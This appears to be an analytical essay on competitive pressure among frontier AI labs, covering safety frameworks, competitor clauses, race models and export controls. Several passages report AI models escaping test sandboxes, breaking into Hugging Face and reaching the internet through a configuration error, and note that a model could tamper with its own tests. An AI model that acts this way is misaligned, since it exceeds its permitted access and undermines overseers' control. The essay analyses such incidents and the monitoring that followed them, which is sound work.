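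A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In it, OpenAI says that more frequent releases call for "scalable evaluations", automated tests that every covered model takes. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, follow when an internal committee wants more evidence. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that it now relies less on slow testing by people, but they disagree about whether automated tests make up for that.

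Competition only partly explains the faster pace. OpenAI also points out that new reasoning methods can improve a model with less training than before. It released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and it might have released models more often even without Google and Anthropic close behind. But a company with no close rivals could have spent the time it saved on testing.

Labs have also released models before publishing the documents that describe their safety tests, or without publishing them at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each promised to be open about how they handle severe risks.

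| Model | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No separate document | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

A late document shows that outsiders could not check the tests in time, but it doesn't show that the tests were short or that fear of a rival caused the delay. xAI's delay was part of a pattern, because the company had also promised a final safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August.

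OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken its models. In a memo, Sam Altman told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of advertising and several other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the extra effort had helped but was not why the model came out that week. Judging by public accounts of the memo, the work OpenAI postponed was commercial. A lab that fears being overtaken can delay other products before shortening its safety testing.

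In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its safety document for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, working under time pressure, had used the model to repair the software that was testing it. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with its own tests this way. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the company itself rather than an unnamed source, and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

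The same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work for long periods without human direction. The 2025 framework gives some support to both readings, because it requires a report on such safeguards for any model rated High, but the requirement appears in a table row about long periods of independent work.

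The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Policies that mention competitors

Several labs have written the argument into their safety policies through competitor clauses, which let a company relax a safeguard if a rival proceeds without one. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025. Before then, it had said it would not release any model it judged to pose more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025).

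The clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements when another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger, for example by planning and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended computer systems by itself. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this, and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

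Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10. Labs A and B both have this clause and score 8, and a third developer releases a similar model with a score of 3. A and B can now each drop to 4. Neither can cite the other to go lower, because each has to stay above the developer it cites. So the clause prevents a downward spiral among the labs that adopt it, but how far they can drop depends on the least careful developer. It also requires accurate scores, because if A and B each wrongly believed the other was less protective, they could take turns lowering their safeguards.

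The condition about overall risk turns the replaceability claim into a rule. Suppose a careless rival has already created a 5 percent risk of disaster, and five other labs relax their safeguards in response, each adding 0.3 percentage points. Each lab can call its own addition small, but together they raise the risk to 6.5 percent, like Glover's bandits, who each take one bean from every bowl.

OpenAI's rules also allow rivals' conduct to influence its decisions in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have already released. OpenAI need not make a special announcement when this changes the outcome of an ordinary decision. In both cases the group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's executives decide, and a board committee oversees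 them.

Anthropic started from a much stricter position. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

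In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote with a much wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

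The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This combines the competitive-loss claim with the safer-hands claim. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, requires proof that a rival has already acted.

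Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two lists. The first contains protections that it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do, such as filters that block help with biological weapons. The second contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. An appendix describes when Anthropic would delay its work to meet a higher standard. The appendix applies to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

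Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risks, and it would then match or exceed their precautions. If its rivals are close behind and even one is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. This is the most likely case, because the leading American labs were within weeks or months of each other in 2026.

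OpenAI and Anthropic usually cannot see what happens inside their rivals' laboratories, so it matters what each company's policy requires when it is unsure. OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter safeguards in place until the company confirms that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's appendix makes them binding only once the company confirms that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic may therefore go ahead without the stricter safeguards while it is unsure about its rivals, but OpenAI may not.

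Many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. In Anthropic's defense, it made the change openly, before any model forced a decision. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives less protection than it appears to. But Anthropic might have kept the promise, and other labs might have had to match it, which is how the "race to the top" is supposed to work.

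Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. In the February 2025 version, the company recommends some of its measures to the whole industry, saying they would do society little good if only one developer adopted them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
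| **Trigger** | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rivals are far behind, or all of them are careful | Whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| **Effect** | OpenAI may relax its safeguards | Anthropic must delay until it meets a higher standard | Google may not adopt some measures |
| **Who decides** | Executives, advised by an internal committee | A designated safety officer interprets the policy, and the board approves changes | Internal councils |
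| **Public notice** | Required | Required for changes to the policy, but not when a trigger applies | Not part of the condition |

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Read literally, the promise no longer applies once a competitor has released a model that enables the same attack, so Meta would not need a separate clause about competitors. xAI's August 2025 framework relies more on numerical limits, such as requiring its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. An outsider can check whether a model meets such a limit without knowing anything about rivals, but xAI chooses the limit and can change it.

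OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second set of rules written to comply with California and European Union law, does not include the competitor clause. Under these rules, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At least on paper, OpenAI can therefore operate under safety rules that make no exception for a careless rival.

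### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

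The promise answers the safer-hands claim. If a lab wants AGI to be built by a careful developer, it should be glad to let another careful lab finish first. Helping the leading lab would also remove one source of pressure on it to hurry.

Axios reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. If OpenAI was that close, a rival only a few weeks or months behind had probably met the two-year test too. The remaining conditions are matters of opinion, and OpenAI judges them. It can decide that Anthropic is not careful enough or not ahead. When two labs keep overtaking each other, each can always expect to be first. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the conditions.

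The Charter requires OpenAI to stop competing with a leading rival it judges careful, while the competitor clause lets it relax its safeguards and carry on if it judges a rival careless. Under both, a company that wants to keep competing has a reason to judge its rivals careless.

### When labs held back

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. By August, two computer science students had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of computing, so the argument that someone else would do it anyway was correct in this case within six months. OpenAI released the original in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had lost very little by waiting, because it had no product to sell.

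Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By then ChatGPT was widely known. Anthropic's decision may have delayed the public's first chatbot of this kind by half a year, and the company lost the chance to be first in the consumer market. Nobody can know how many of ChatGPT's users it would have won, but this is one of the clearest cases of a lab losing its position through restraint.

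In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training. That July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet through their tools. It then decided, one workload at a time, what could safely resume. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, a different model it had not yet released, might have Critical cyber abilities.

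OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

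OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Its new monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every step and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI said the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If computing were the only bottleneck, work that once took ten weeks would take twelve. The extra computing is still needed after a pause ends, and a rival without such monitoring doesn't need it.

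The monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests.

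OpenAI paused without requiring anyone else to pause, even though it was in a close race. But it also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that can break out of a test can damage the company's own computers and expose it to lawsuits. Labs have less reason to stop when the danger falls mainly on other people.

The pause was also narrower than OpenAI's written rules suggest. Under the 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and it let some of the model's training continue under the new security rules. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, concluded that the model was Critical, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that end a halt, so a halt can be as short as the time the company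 takes to choose them and put them in place. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it was still rewriting the document the month before it released Astra.

Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy change suggested. Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Labs' written commitments have been a poor guide to what they do under pressure.

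OpenAI seems to have lost little ground to its rivals by pausing in August. Axios reported that its release of GPT-6 Astra was heralded as a "generational leap" toward AGI. The pause lasted two weeks, less time than the leading labs usually took to overtake one another earlier in the year, so it is little evidence of how much ground a lab would lose in a six-month halt. Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported.

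Later that month OpenAI paused training again after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

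According to Reuters, OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training. Radar Digital's dates imply that it had already been training again for three weeks. A rival that had paused in response to OpenAI's pause and relied on its announcements would have stayed paused for those three weeks while OpenAI trained.

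## Whether fewer rivals weaken the pressure

Only a handful of companies try to train frontier models because it costs so much. If the number fell further, a lab would have fewer competitors to fear or to cite when defending a risky step. Companies that can gain ground by taking risks may take more of them when they have more competitors, although economists usually welcome competition because it lowers prices and improves products. How much the pressure falls when one competitor leaves depends on how many remain and how closely matched they are.

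### Adding teams to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can overtake a strong one by skimping on safety when µ is small, but capability matters more as µ grows.

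Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers losing to a rival 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, so all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/µ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins. This happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

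When µ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Lowering its safety level improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races, but a team with four rivals will probably lose, so it worries less about the danger of its own AI. If enmity is only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent with five teams and zero with two.

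More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, because a strong team expects to win anyway. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. When ability matters a lot (µ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. The same increase in teams raises it from 67 to 83 percent when ability matters little (µ = 1) and enmity is 1.

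### How much danger a month's delay must avoid

In that model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan lets every lab add to the danger. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. More of this research shortens the period, which leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

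Gan adds up the danger over time as cumulative hazard. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year comes to 0.12, which corresponds to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer. With *N* equally matched labs, each lab accepts the extra month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

- *r* is the discount rate, the share of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
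- κ measures how much an early finish helps a lab win commercial leadership. At Gan's value of 0.075, or 7.5 percent a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize for leadership as a share of the whole industry's value. Gan makes the prize three times as large as the value each lab keeps without it, so π = 3/(3 + *N*).

The condition comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by slowing down alone for a month. The lab is responsible for 1/*N* of the danger, so it gains *V*/*N*. It loses *r* because its payoff comes later, and it also becomes less likely to win the prize. A lab that is level with the others wins with probability 1/*N*, and a month's delay lowers this by κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize and dividing by the lab's expected value gives a loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. The delay is worthwhile if *V*/*N* is at least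 *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition above.

| Labs | Required cut in hazard, percent per month of delay | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.60 = 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.50 = 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 0.43 = 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
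| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs in this example always spend 5 percent of their compute on safety, so they can spend at most 95 percent on research. The common rule sets the single pace that is best for the labs together. It takes all the danger into account, and no lab gains ground on another, so only *r* is left. Putting *N* = 1 into the formula gives the same answer. Going from four labs to two cuts the requirement by about half, but going from two to one cuts it by 95 percent, so two labs are still racing. Even a mild common rule that delayed three labs by at most a year would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, a slightly larger drop than removing one of the three would bring.

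All these inputs are illustrative, so the table is not evidence that real racing is this dangerous. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that three racing labs spend half their compute on research, and chose κ to fit. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent.

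Gan's conclusion about the number of labs also depends on an assumption. In the main version, total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are, so each lab becomes less dangerous as others join. If each lab's hazard stays fixed instead, the required cut is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Labs may then do less research as the market grows beyond three. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

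#### Restraint, publication and audits

If one of the three labs cuts its research to the common rule's level, the other two slow down from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. This 18-point drop is only about 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs, but it is large enough to contradict the replaceability claim. The competitive-loss claim does hold here, because by Gan's formulas the restrained lab finishes about four years after the others and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty.

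Rivals are more likely to match a lab's restraint when there are fewer of them. In Gan's model with *N* labs, a small slowdown by one lab leads the others to slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps without it. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs that number is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four labs, the prize has to be worth more than eight times what a lab keeps without it.

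If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately and in full, there would be no contest, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would speed up all the labs, and each lab would bear all the danger its own research added, so it would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan points out that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

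Safety audits leave each lab free to choose its speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal checks and outside audits. To estimate what such audits might achieve, Gan raises the share of compute that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. The labs offset part of the benefit by going faster, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute. With the same share for safety under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. Audits might also catch a dangerous model before its release, which the calculation leaves out.

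#### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute, so a market with more labs also has more chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". With more firms, the industry still puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

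They also find a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Tan's two states were in the same position because each assumed the other would rush.

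Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it may also make AGI safer, because they can put more resources into safety as well as speed. Limiting compute in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe by reducing the safety work firms do.

### Competition among garages and banks

Nobody has tested these models on AI labs, but economists have measured how competition affects misconduct and risk in other industries. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only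 about 7 percent of cars fail, that is about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail.

Other details make cheating the likely explanation. The effect appeared only for cars from before 2001, whose test results were easier for mechanics to manipulate. Facilities that tested only their own company's or government agency's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were other facilities nearby.

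The first competitor had about three times the average effect, which fits Gan's large difference between one lab and two. The effect kept growing until about the fifth or sixth competitor. Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Microsoft behaved similarly in 2023 when it rushed out its Bing chatbot, since it had few search customers to lose and could win many.

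Banks face a problem closer to an AI lab's, because a bank that takes a bad risk can destroy itself. Until the 1980s, American states kept out banks from other states. They then opened their borders at different times, and banks near a newly opened border faced more new competition than banks far from it. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) used these differences to study 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. When a bank went from low to high competition, its risk rose by about 50 percent, measured by swings in its share price and losses on the worst trading days.

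Competition lowered the banks' profits and the value of staying in business, so they had less to lose by failing. They lent more to new customers, whom they knew less well, and earned more outside ordinary lending. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Does More Banking Competition Actually Make Our Financial System Safer?* (2026), a summary of the version published in 2023, adds that the banks lowered their lending standards. If labs behave like these banks, a lab with secure profits will be more careful than one struggling to survive.

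Competition could also make banks safer, because it lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers less likely to default. An earlier study found fewer bad loans after the same change in the law, although Jiang and colleagues suspect that other differences between the states could explain that. While the change seems to have made banks riskier, it also seems to have made their accounts more reliable. Jiang and colleagues found in *Competition and bank opacity* that with more competition, banks manipulated their reserves for bad loans less and had to correct their published accounts less often.

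Carlson, Correia and Luck, in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied a nineteenth-century American rule that required twice as much capital to open a bank in a town with more than 6,000 people. In the published version (2022), they conclude that banks in markets with lower entry barriers lent more, and that the extra lending was associated with more economic activity. Those banks also took more risks and were more likely to default.

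*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers a way to apply this mixed evidence to AI. Much of a company's safety work also improves its product, so competition should make labs prevent many kinds of accident. For example, a chatbot that insults its users will lose them. Research on rare catastrophes is an exception, and the essay argues that the frontier companies neglect it. Customers do not notice a small chance of catastrophe when they choose a chatbot, and most of the victims would be other people. These customers resemble the New York drivers who wanted their cars to pass inspection even though their neighbors would breathe the exhaust.

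Competition does not always encourage misconduct. In Thanassoulis's (2022) economic model, markets with many small firms are not prone to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. The leading AI labs sell similar general-purpose models to many of the same customers rather than specializing in niches.

### The market in 2026

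The number of frontier labs depends on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still count. There are three if only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic count, five with Meta and xAI, and about nine with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Gan's formula requires a cut of 8.3 percent for three labs and 12.5 percent for five.

Fewer companies supply the labs' most important inputs.

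| Input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns on chips | ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia is the largest, and Google and others design their own |
| Rented data centers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest |

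A newcomer with money and good researchers still has to get chips from this short chain of suppliers, which makes it harder for others to replace a lab that holds back. But the suppliers earn more by selling to many labs, so they have little reason to limit the number of labs. Researchers also leave to found new companies. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, so a merger of two labs might not reduce the number of rivals for long.

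Some developers also have more influence than others. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated developers who could copy the choices of their connections. Unsafe development was less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few than when all were equally connected. They conclude that a regulator in such an industry could change everyone's behavior by focusing on a few developers. If AI companies copy the leaders in this way, safer practices at three labs could spread to the rest.

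### Two close rivals and many distant ones

The number of labs may matter less than the distance between the leaders. In another version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows everyone's capability, and the gap Δ between the two best teams is the only capability difference that affects the danger. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can win only by setting its own safety at least Δ lower, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team gives up if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to the maximum of 1 if Δ/*e* is higher.

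If enmity is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the leader's safety equals the gap of 0.05, and the chance of disaster is 95 percent. If there are six teams instead, with the leader at 0.90 and the next best at 0.40, the gap is 0.50 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The four weakest teams have no effect. When capabilities are random, adding teams raises the danger only because it makes a close rival more likely. With µ = 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

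Similarly, in Gan's model, gaining a month is worth 2.25 percent of a lab's expected value when two labs are level. This falls to about 0.8 percent for a lab that is already two years ahead.

The three leading labs are so close that their small number does little to relieve the pressure. Closing the fifth lab would barely change the pressure on the leader, and if the second and third merged, the leader would still have a rival a few weeks behind. Similarly, stopping one of two fast rivals would cause much less counterfactual delay than stopping both.

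Close rivals have less reason to hurry if they share in one another's success. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents reported by the New York Times, so it would have gained something if Anthropic had won. Bova and colleagues study a promise that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half and the losers value the gifts as much as they would value winning, the effective enmity halves, and a gap that supported a safety level of 0.25 then supports a level of 0.50.

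Fewer rivals can also monitor one another more easily. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model must see each other's progress to slow down together. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once and cannot reward a rival that holds back. Three labs that watch each other continuously are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, although antitrust law limits what they may agree to do.

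### The costs of concentration

A single lab would have nobody to race, but nobody could check its power either. OpenAI's founders worried about this danger and responded to it by building a second lab. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that one of OpenAI's goals was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but they objected that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could give Musk the same kind of control.

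A monopolist might also be less careful than Gan's formula suggests. In the model, a single lab moves slowly because a catastrophe would destroy its own future profits, but it ignores everyone else's losses. Its managers might also think the danger is tiny, and no competitor would be able to prove them wrong.

With fewer rivals, customers would probably pay more and wait longer for improvements. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and methods explain part of the fall, but a lab without rivals would have had less reason to pass on the savings. Slower progress would also delay any benefits in medicine or science. A concentrated AI market might be safer but produce less wealth, like the nineteenth-century towns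 with fewer banks.

A few established companies can also agree to do less for safety. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models in which fierce competition leads carmakers to cheat more on emissions. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI labs that meet privately could likewise agree to take precautions or to skip some.

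Companies that are already ahead may also favor rules that only they can afford. In New York, inexperienced garages responded most strongly to competition, which gives some support for keeping newcomers out. But high barriers also keep out a newcomer that would be more careful than the incumbents, and Anthropic defends its own existence by saying it is that kind of newcomer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed could improve matters in some markets. UChicago Harris explains that it could encourage private competitors to be more careful too.

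If all the leading American labs merged into one company, it would still have Chinese rivals, but the nearest would be months behind instead of weeks. The company would then have much more time for precautions, provided that rival did not catch up in the meantime.

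## Whether export controls remove the foreign rival

The United States restricts chip exports to keep Chinese labs from catching up. Dario Amodei argues that the same restrictions could let American labs slow down. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within a year or two, or a little longer, while Demis Hassabis expected it to take five to ten years. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied that he could just slow down. Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. But if the United States did not sell China the chips, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he was very confident the two of them could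 work that out.

Export controls weaken the "someone else will do it anyway" argument only if they slow Chinese labs, those labs fall further behind as a result, and American labs use the larger lead to be more careful. The evidence is good that controls slow Chinese labs, mixed on how much they lengthen the lead, and poor on whether American labs would use it to be careful.

### The chip rules since 2022

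The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has changed its rules on AI chips many times, and not every change has hurt China.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS covers more chips, more countries and Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
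| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration allows the H20 again | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump approves sales of the more powerful H200, and BIS starts reviewing licenses case by case | Looser |
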